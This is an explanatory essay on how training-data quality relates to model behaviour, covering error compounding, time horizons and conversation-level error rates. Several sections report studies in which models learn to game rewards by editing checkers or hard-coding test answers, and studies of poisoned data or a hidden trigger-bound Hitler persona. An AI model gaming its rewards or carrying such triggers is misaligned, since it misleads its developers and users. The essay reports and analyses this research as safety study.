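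With real cheats, the starting rate is a less reliable guide. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems where a model could earn full marks by exploiting a loophole, and noted when at least half of the replies were cheats. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The same starting model reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the learning rate (the size of each update), the number of replies per problem or the order of the problems. Models tended to reach it sooner when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where few correct replies compete with the cheats. When the same problems were put in an order chosen to delay cheating, models reached the 50 percent mark 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard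 orders. A count of good and bad items in the dataset would be the same for all of these orders.

A small number of bad examples in fine-tuning can also set off this growth. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write solutions to arithmetic puzzles in which the solver can also edit the program that checks the answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the check, of which about 1.2 percent were cheats. After fine-tuning on this set, models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several of them began cheating within 100 updates. One, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with a cheating rate of 85 percent when sampled at a temperature of 1 and 96 percent with the greedy method, which always takes the most probable token. The greedy method improves a model that is usually good, but it made this one cheat more. Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same data,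 stayed near zero throughout. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached about 60 percent without being trained on any of the cheating examples.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the percentage of cheats in sets of 2,000 examples, and found that models fine-tuned on 5 percent cheats started cheating later than those fine-tuned on 10 or 20 percent. They conclude that the percentage matters, in contrast to Souly and colleagues' result. But because the sets were all the same size, the number of cheats rose with the percentage, from 100 to 400, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

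Other models vary just as widely. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to cheat in real training tasks. They first trained four open models on about 70,000 documents describing ways to cheat. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers described the cheats in the prompt itself and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most of the settings tried. In one run, a model learned to cheat and later stopped.

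For a developer, the nearest thing to a percentage of good data in reinforcement learning is the percentage of sound tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a spring review flagged over 10 percent of the training environments in the company's production mix, where an environment is a task together with its scoring. Some of the flagged tasks were broken or misconfigured, and others invited cheating. The share of cheats in training can't be calculated from the number of tasks that invite cheating, because it also depends on how often the model finds the loophole and what happens after that. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared.

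Replies from reinforcement learning can also end up in the next fine-tuning dataset. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the scoring happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy replies were 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only to replies with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. Some of the model's replies then became fine-tuning data, which made the habit stronger. When OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

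## Can training data be judged good or bad one example at a time?

The shares computed so far differ in how much each example counts, but in all of them a judge marks an example good or bad and the mark then stays fixed. Averaging such marks is plain arithmetic. The proportional claim also needs the examples' effects to behave like the marks: a good example improves the trained model by some amount, a bad one worsens it, and the amounts add up. If v(D) measures how well a model behaves after training on dataset D, this property, called additivity, means that

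v(D) = v₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where v₀ is the model's behaviour before this training and aᵢ is the contribution of example i. For the formula to hold, aᵢ has to be the same whatever else the dataset contains.

Judging examples one at a time can fail with as few as two conversations, even if every judge agrees on the marks. Suppose that only two of the good medication replies in the invented dataset give the dose of a certain drug, and that the model needs only one of them to learn it. Deleting either reply alone changes nothing, so each seems to contribute nothing, but the model won't learn the dose if both are deleted.

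### Quality as a property of the process

In *What is data quality?*, Sang Michael Xie argues that quality belongs to a data source, not to individual examples. Xie defines it as how well a model scores on the tasks people want it for after training on data from that source, with the model, the training method and the amount of computing held fixed. Good data for a mathematics model therefore differs from good data for a legal one.

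Xie first considers scoring each document on its own, so that a developer could keep the best million documents on the web. But if the best document has a million copies, the dataset will be one text repeated a million times. A model trained on it would learn almost nothing, even though every item is excellent. Developers remove duplicates, which solves this case, but the general problem remains because a score for one document can't reflect what the other documents already supply.

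Scoring a whole dataset, by training a model on it and testing the model, avoids this. Xie objects that the score depends partly on which examples the developer happened to collect, and that this method makes no use of the known fact that datasets of different sizes from the same source give predictable scores. Xie therefore assigns quality to the data-generating process, which is the whole procedure for collecting and filtering the data. Its quality is the average score over the datasets it might produce. The procedure can depend on the budget, since a developer with a smaller training budget may filter more strictly.

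Applying this definition takes a lot of compute, because measuring quality means training models. Xie grants that people usually assume good data for one model will be good for another, and where that is true, scores for single documents are a useful shortcut. Xie is also writing about performance on tasks in general, where nobody doubts that variety matters. It is less obvious that the argument extends to honesty or harmlessness. A reply that insults the user seems bad, and a list of numbers seems harmless, whatever else is in the dataset. Several experiments have tested these intuitions.

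### Harmless examples with harmful effects

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only replies made up of numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these replies and asked it about its favourite animal. A judge who read all 10,000 replies would find nothing about animals and nothing to mark as bad.

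When the teacher loved wolves, the student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent, but the result depended heavily on the training settings. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on to the model and leaving its original internal numbers unchanged. The rate was about 1 percent with the smallest add-ons and about 10 percent with the largest. When they trained all of the model's internal numbers instead, the effect disappeared. The rate also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It reached 97.9 percent when they used a system prompt that named ChatGPT in both training and testing. When they trained with the model's usual system prompt and tested with none, it stayed at about 13 percent or below.

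Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their explanation may not cover every case, since Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. The fragility makes the effect less worrying in practice, but it is another reason not to judge examples one at a time, because the same lists of numbers change one student and leave another unchanged. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) that the effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model, as if the numbers carried a fingerprint of that model.

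Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training. So two datasets generated by the same process, with the same marks, can have quite different effects. A developer trains on only one of them, so an average over the others, like Xie's, may give little reassurance about safety.

No reader could see the pattern in those numbers. In another experiment from 2025, by Betley and colleagues, the pattern is visible, but only when examples are read together. The dataset, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), has 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. After training GPT-4.1 on this data, the researchers asked its name using the same instruction,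 and 31 percent of its answers included "Hitler". On a set of general questions with that instruction, 11 percent of its answers were misaligned. Without the instruction, the model behaved normally.

Evans told Qureshi that the team had carefully kept politics out of the 90 facts, yet the model expressed Hitler's political views. Many people like Wagner, and only the combined facts point to Hitler, so a filter that checks one example at a time would pass the entire dataset. Evans acknowledged that a person who read all 90 facts might well guess the answer, but an obscure figure would be harder to identify. The team got similar results with US presidents, including some of the earliest.

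A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model treats each fact as evidence about whose answers it is learning to give, as the persona view of training suggests. Suppose also that the odds that the answers are Hitler's start at one in a million and double with each fact.

| Facts seen | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001 percent |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent |
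| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1,000,000 | 51 percent |
| 30 | about 1,074 to 1 | 99.9 percent |

Each fact adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, but not to the probability, which is closer to what a user would notice. The first ten facts barely change the probability, and the next ten raise it by half. Souly and colleagues' poisoning attack followed the same general pattern, failing with 100 planted documents and succeeding with 250.

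Harmless examples can make a model misaligned even if they don't identify anybody. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. This is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of example, usually a bad one, leads to broad bad behaviour.

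### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Sometimes the harmful part of an example is visible, but the judge is assessing something else. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, describes such a case. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests each, one of which was wrong. A model can pass the wrong test only by cheating, such as by writing in the expected answer for that one input. When a system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests at any cost, the model cheated in 28 percent of its replies.

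The researchers then generated ten replies per problem, favoured honest solutions, filtered out any remaining cheats and checked samples by hand. This left 146 honest examples. They removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples. It then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the encouragement in the prompts, training on the same solutions made the model cheat less.

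The effect probably comes from the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent. Training without the encouraging prompt then rewarded the model for bringing up such thoughts unprompted. By a stricter standard, the dataset was arguably never 100 percent good, because the marks covered only the final code. Readers of the post suggested training on the code alone to see whether the effect would disappear, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test.

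The effect also depended on the starting model. Training on the same 146 examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. A reply that mentions the option of cheating and then rejects it could plausibly increase cheating in a model whose replies seldom mention that option, and reduce it in a model that usually cheats. In every model tested, though, training without the encouraging prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

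### Bad examples with good effects

Changing the prompt can also make bad replies less harmful as training data. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is used. Tan and colleagues first tried this on a harmless trait. They rewrote the answers to a set of mathematics questions so that half were in Spanish and half in French. A model fine-tuned on these answers responded to general questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. The replies in the training data were unchanged, but the resulting model never answered in Spanish.

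They got a similar result with bad behaviour. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code greatly reduced the model's misaligned answers to other questions, though it still wrote insecure code. The line had a similar effect with examples of cheating and of the odd aesthetic tastes. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad reply less surprising, so training on it does less to push the model towards a general change.

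A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), supports this explanation. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, and how well it then protected the model. The correlation was 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth used a base model that didn't follow the instructions, so there was nothing to compare.

In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, every training example was a program that cheated by returning a fixed value to pass the one visible test. By any count of final answers, this dataset was 0 percent good. Yet with two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. They think it still learned from the cheats to follow requests and write valid code.

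The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction was to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing only the word "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The protection is also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction about playing an unexpected character to the Hitler dataset, and in nine of ten training runs this suppressed the persona when the model had no system prompt. But when they tested with the training instruction in place, the model claimed to be Hitler in nearly all of its answers.

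Bad text can help in pretraining too, if the developer plans further steps. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5. They then used several methods to make the models less toxic and scored the models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 100. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Another, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

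| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The untreated models fit the proportional claim, with more toxic text in training giving more toxic replies. After treatment the order reversed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model forming a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else. Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on 4chan. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10 percent and rose again beyond it.

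The models were small, and Li and colleagues trained only two for each mixture, so the best share of 4chan text for a large commercial model could be quite different. The experiment still supports Xie's point that quality depends on the training method. A developer planning to release the base model should leave out the 4chan text, while one planning to use DPO might want to include some.

### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

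If marks on single examples are unreliable, perhaps someone who reads the whole dataset could predict its effect on a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test of this with 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as flattery and deception. For each question, a forecaster must predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, each with one misaligned option. They tested forecasts on the five strongest models and on datasets that the forecasting method had not seen.

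They scored forecasts by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers prompted 17 leading AI models to make forecasts directly. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. When the models being trained forecast their own behaviour, the score was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

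The researchers' own method reached 0.801. An AI agent first searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step rates how coherently the data push towards each failure, with a consistent trait rating higher than scattered errors. The method uses the highest rating as a measure of how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is in general and how often the model showed it before training, but relies mostly on the measure of breadth. The most useful predictor was therefore a property of the whole dataset, which counting bad examples would not measure.

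The choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or failure mode did. Data quality may depend on the model in principle, as Xie says, but some datasets may still be risky for most models.

Using forecasts about a whole dataset to find its bad rows proved harder. The researchers used their forecasts to remove suspect rows from 1,000 examples of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models, with a tie in one. Compared with deleting the same number of rows at random, however, the results were mixed. When an auditing program held open conversations with GPT-4.1, training on the filtered data raised the model's misalignment score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the full data, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers suggest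 that this may be partly because their forecasts describe whole datasets, while filtering acts on single rows.

They also tried deleting half of the rows at random. On average this doesn't change the percentage of good examples, yet it gave the worst multiple-choice results of the four approaches for three of the four models.

Groups of similar examples may be a better unit to judge than single examples. *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a tool from the AI company Goodfire that works at this level. Before DPO training on about 260,000 pairs of replies, the tool examines how a model represents the data internally and predicts which behaviours will become more common. The predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90 percent of the variation in what the model learned. One group of pairs involved requests for resources on sensitive topics. After training, the model offered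 many more links on these topics, almost all of them invented. Goodfire, which sells the tool, says its interventions only partly fixed this problem.

### When effects do add up

The strongest evidence for additivity comes from data attribution, the study of how much each training example contributes to a model's output. *Datamodels* (2022) predicts a model's output with a linear formula that adds up a fixed value for each example in the training set. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), which applies the idea to making models forget data, reports that such formulas are often accurate enough, even though neural network training is not linear.

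A newer method computes the values directly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight, normally 1, and calculate how fast the model's loss on a test question q would change if the weight of example i rose slightly. Call this rate yqi. Removing an example means lowering its weight from 1 to 0, so for a set S of removed examples

change in loss on question q ≈ −(the sum of yqi over every example i in S)

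To check the formula, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1 percent of the data, retrained the model and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means the predictions ranked the results perfectly. For an image classifier it was 0.96. Earlier methods reached only 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. As expected, the new predictions were less accurate when 20 percent of the data was removed, because the formula extends the effect of a small change in a straight line.

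These results show that additivity can be close to exact under certain conditions. Ilyas and Engstrom fix every source of randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a weight never causes a sudden jump in the result. Many standard training methods aren't smooth, but developers can often make them so with slight changes. The calculation takes a lot of computing, because each test question needs its own pass back through the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computing needed by measuring well-chosen combinations of questions and estimating the rest.

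Even where the sums work, they don't give an example a single goodness. The value yqi has two subscripts, so an example has as many values as there are test questions, and it may help with one question and hurt with another. To get one number, somebody has to decide how much each question matters. If question q makes up a fraction μq of real use and there are k questions, a natural choice is

goodness of example i = −(μ₁y₁ᵢ + μ₂y₂ᵢ + … + μₖyₖᵢ)

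with a minus sign because a higher loss is worse. The mix of questions has now entered the definition of a good training example, much as Xie argues it should. The values also describe an example's effect alongside the rest of one particular dataset, and adding or removing enough other data would change them.

Random deletion can also miss the joint effect of many examples. Removing a random 1 percent of the Hitler dataset would take out about one of the 90 facts on average, and the other 89 would still point to the same man. Somebody would have to remove most of the facts together to see their joint effect. And these methods predict the loss, which changes gradually. People usually care about conduct, such as whether a model lies, and that can change abruptly once the odds pass a certain point.

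Additivity is therefore most plausible for small changes to a large dataset, when the model and training method are fixed, the examples concern separate matters, and the outcome is gradual. Ordinary factual errors often fit this description. Suppose the 46 bad medication replies in the invented dataset contain unrelated slips, each about a different drug. Each slip then mainly affects answers about its own drug, so correcting half of them should remove roughly half of the harm. If all 46 instead urge customers to ignore their doctors, the per-example share is still 99 percent, but the model could adopt this common theme as a trait that might also show up in answers to everyday questions. Correcting half of the replies might then achieve very little, because the other 23 could be enough to teach the trait.

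## What would it mean for a model to be 99 percent good?

Suppose a model copied the invented dataset perfectly, and its users asked about everyday matters, coding and medication in the same proportions. As in the dataset, 99 percent of its replies and between 95.2 and 99.9 percent of its tokens would be good. People who rely on a chatbot often care about more than single replies, such as whether a whole conversation went well, whether the model finished a task, or whether a particular user ever received harmful advice. To convert a percentage for replies into one for conversations or users, we need to know how the bad replies are spread among them.

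Larger units, such as whole conversations, may also need their own judge. Replies, like training examples, can be harmless individually but harmful together. OpenAI notes in its work on self-harm that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A reply that looks fine alone may be a bad answer to somebody who mentioned a plan to harm themselves twenty messages earlier. The arithmetic below uses a simpler rule: a conversation is bad if it contains at least one bad reply.

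### From replies to conversations

Let e be the probability that a reply is bad, and suppose that errors are independent, so that one bad reply makes another neither more nor less likely. Each reply is good with probability 1 − e, and all n replies in a conversation are good with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1 percent of replies are bad and a conversation has 100 replies, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

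| Replies | Chance of a failure, 1 percent bad | Chance of a failure, 0.1 percent bad | Chance of a failure, 0.01 percent bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

A developer who wants 99 percent of 100-reply conversations to contain no bad reply therefore needs a model that gives about one bad reply in 10,000. If only 99 percent of a model's replies are good, a user who has twenty conversations of five replies each has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one bad reply, the same as in a single 100-reply conversation.

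### When errors cluster

Errors are rarely independent, and dependence between them changes the answer a great deal. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations of 100 replies each, and 1,000 of the 100,000 replies are bad.

| How the bad replies fall | Replies that are good | Conversations with no bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same 10 conversations | 99% | 99% |
| Independently | 99% | 37% |
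| One in each conversation | 99% | 0% |

If all we know is that 99 percent of replies are good, the percentage of good conversations could be anything from 0 to 99. The percentage of users who see no bad reply also depends on how the bad replies are distributed. Suppose 100 users had ten of these conversations each, and ten of the thousand conversations were bad. If the bad conversations all belonged to one user, 99 percent of users would see no bad reply. If they belonged to ten different users, 90 percent would. With independent errors, almost every user would see a bad reply.

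Errors cluster partly because some subjects are harder than others and a conversation tends to stay on one subject. A model that copied the invented dataset would give bad replies 0.2 percent of the time on everyday questions, 4 percent on coding and 46 percent on medication. If every conversation had 100 replies on a single subject, and errors were independent within it, a bad reply would appear in 18 percent of everyday conversations, 98 percent of coding conversations and practically all medication conversations. Overall, 26 percent of conversations would contain a bad reply, compared with 63 percent if every reply had the same 1 percent chance of being bad. A model's earlier replies are also part of its context, so it may repeat a mistake, which would concentrate the errors further.

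METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, runs a model six times on each of its tasks, which are mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded all six times on only 1 task in 64.

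This limits how much retrying helps. GPT-5 would still leave about a third of these tasks unsolved after six attempts, whereas if each attempt had an independent, even chance of success, at least one of the six would succeed 98 percent of the time. Retrying helps even less if the operator uses greedy decoding, which tends to repeat the same failure.

### Do small errors ruin long outputs?

The at-least-one-failure formula underlies a common argument that language models can't be reliable over long outputs. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, an output of 1,000 tokens is free of errors only 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is.

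The argument assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the whole output. Often all three assumptions are false. Many tokens are nearly certain from their context, and whether the answer is right depends on a few of them. If only 10 of the 1,000 tokens could go wrong, each with a 1 percent chance, the output would be right about 90 percent of the time. A model can also correct a wrong step a few lines later.

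But one error can also lead to others, which makes long outputs worse than the formula predicts. Researchers have studied this in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver gets few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. A small mistake may take it there, where it is more likely to make another. Language models have a similar problem when they continue their own text.

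Suppose the program errs with probability e at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that in the worst case every step after its first mistake is also wrong. In a task of H steps, a first mistake at step 1 spoils H steps, one at step 2 spoils H − 1, and so on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most e, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

e × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = eH(H + 1)/2

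In this worst case, the average number of bad steps grows with the square of the task's length. With e at 0.1 percent, a 10-step task has 0.055 bad steps on average and a 100-step task has 4.9, which is 89 times as many. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be eH, and the 100-step task would have only ten times as many bad steps as the 10-step task.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the general form of this bound. Up to a constant factor,

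lost reward ≤ R × H × L

Here L is the program's average error rate per step in the situations the expert reaches, and R is the largest total reward a task can give. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the bound grows with H². Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that no smaller bound holds in general, since the loss can grow this fast even in a task with only three situations.

Foster and colleagues then show that the loss need not grow this way if the program trains with the logarithmic loss, which is the same kind of loss that language models use. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a program that applies one rule throughout the task, the bound becomes, again up to a constant,

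lost reward ≤ R × log(K) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and K is the number of rules that the program chooses between. H has disappeared. If the reward is a single point for finishing the task, a longer task is no harder to imitate. If every step can earn a point, the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

Each demonstration tests a rule over a whole run. A rule that would depart from the expert at some point in 1 percent of runs has only a 0.7 percent chance of matching every one of 500 demonstrations, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. Training therefore limits the percentage of runs that contain any mistake. If the error rate per step stays the same as runs get longer, the errors must be concentrated in a few bad runs.

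These results depend on conditions that human writing doesn't meet. People answer the same question in many different ways. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's choices vary and every step can earn reward, growth with the square of the length is sometimes unavoidable. The growth becomes linear again if mistakes are recoverable, meaning roughly that an expert who took over after a wrong action could still do nearly as well. The theory also assumes that one of the rules the imitator can choose from matches the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse. Small experiments on generating text had mostly similar but less clear-cut results.

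The bounds therefore don't show whether a given model will fail at long tasks, but they are a reason to check whether it can recover from a mistake, which its error rate per token doesn't measure.

### A success rate needs a task length

METR measures AI models' performance on long tasks with a "time horizon". It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

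The 50 percent horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. "The model succeeds half the time" could describe models from either period, although the tasks are now far longer.

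We can also use such data to check whether errors occur at a constant rate. If they did, and any error ruined the task, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks, if errors built up at a constant rate | Success on 4–8 hour tasks, OpenAI's estimate |
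|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

In both months, the agents did much better on the longer tasks than a constant error rate would predict. An earlier METR result also conflicts with a constant rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes. At a constant error rate, its 80 percent horizon would then be about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. These numbers are uncertain, partly because METR had few long tasks and later corrected a mistake in its calculations. But they suggest that the model failed at a fair number of short tasks and still completed many long ones, as we would expect if failure depended more on the particular task than on its length.

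Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

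Recovery from errors probably explains part of the progress on long tasks. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. It is hard to tell how much of the growth comes from recovery and how much from making fewer mistakes, since a success rate counts a task the same whether the model corrected its mistakes or made none.

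Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's benchmark with work inside AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours on the benchmark. For real tasks, Naam estimates an 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier than the benchmark, which has clear instructions and automatic scoring.

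METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task. A model that solves 990 of them has produced 990 useful answers, but in a task where each step depends on the one before, the first uncorrected error could ruin everything after it.

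### Counting users or messages

The unit matters just as much when the thing being counted is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show possible signs of mental distress when using ChatGPT. These figures describe what users write, and a message that shows distress may well get a good reply.

| Possible sign in users' messages | Users active in a given week | Messages |
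|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |

For psychosis and mania, the figure for users is seven times the figure for messages. The two figures for suicide aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

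The gap between the two columns depends on how many messages people send and how concentrated the signs are among users. Suppose the average user sends 35 messages a week. If signs of psychosis or mania appeared independently in 0.01 percent of messages, about 0.35 percent of users would show one in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07 percent of users, so the signs would be concentrated in fewer people, who would send an average of five such messages each.

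The percentage also depends on the period measured. If the same people showed these signs every week, the figure for a whole year would still be 0.07 percent of users. If each week's group were independent of the last, it would be about 3.6 percent. We can't tell from a weekly figure which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI reports the model's own failures separately. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, an automated judge rated an updated GPT-5 as complying with the company's guidelines 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. So multiplying the 8 percent of failures by the 0.01 percent of messages, which gives 8 in a million, wouldn't show how many messages get a bad reply of this kind.

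The company also estimates that the update reduced bad replies to challenging mental health conversations by 65 percent in real traffic. The rate of bad replies could have fallen from 60 percent to 21 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

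## When does a 99 percent good dataset give a 99 percent good model?

The figures for conversations, tasks and users all start from the rate at which a model gives bad replies, and the proportional claim is a prediction of that rate. The prediction is exactly right if four conditions hold:

- For every prompt, the model gives good replies as often as the training data do.
- Users send prompts in the same proportions as the training mix.
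- The operator samples one reply at a temperature of 1 and shows it to the user, whatever it is.
- The same judge labels the data and the model's replies, and counts the same unit in both.

To see why, let π(c) be the fraction of training conversations with prompt c, and g(c) the fraction of the replies to that prompt that are good. With each conversation counted once, the good share of the data is

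π(c₁)g(c₁) + π(c₂)g(c₂) + …

A model that meets the first condition has a probability g(c) of giving a good reply to prompt c. If users send prompt c with probability μ(c), the good share of its replies is

μ(c₁)g(c₁) + μ(c₂)g(c₂) + …

The two sums are equal when μ and π are the same. For the invented dataset, both come to 99 percent.

Meeting the conditions guarantees a 99 percent good model, but a model can also reach 99 percent by coincidence. For example, a model that gave good replies to 100 percent of everyday questions, 94 percent of coding questions and 54 percent of medication questions would also be 99 percent good overall, although it matched the data in only one slice.

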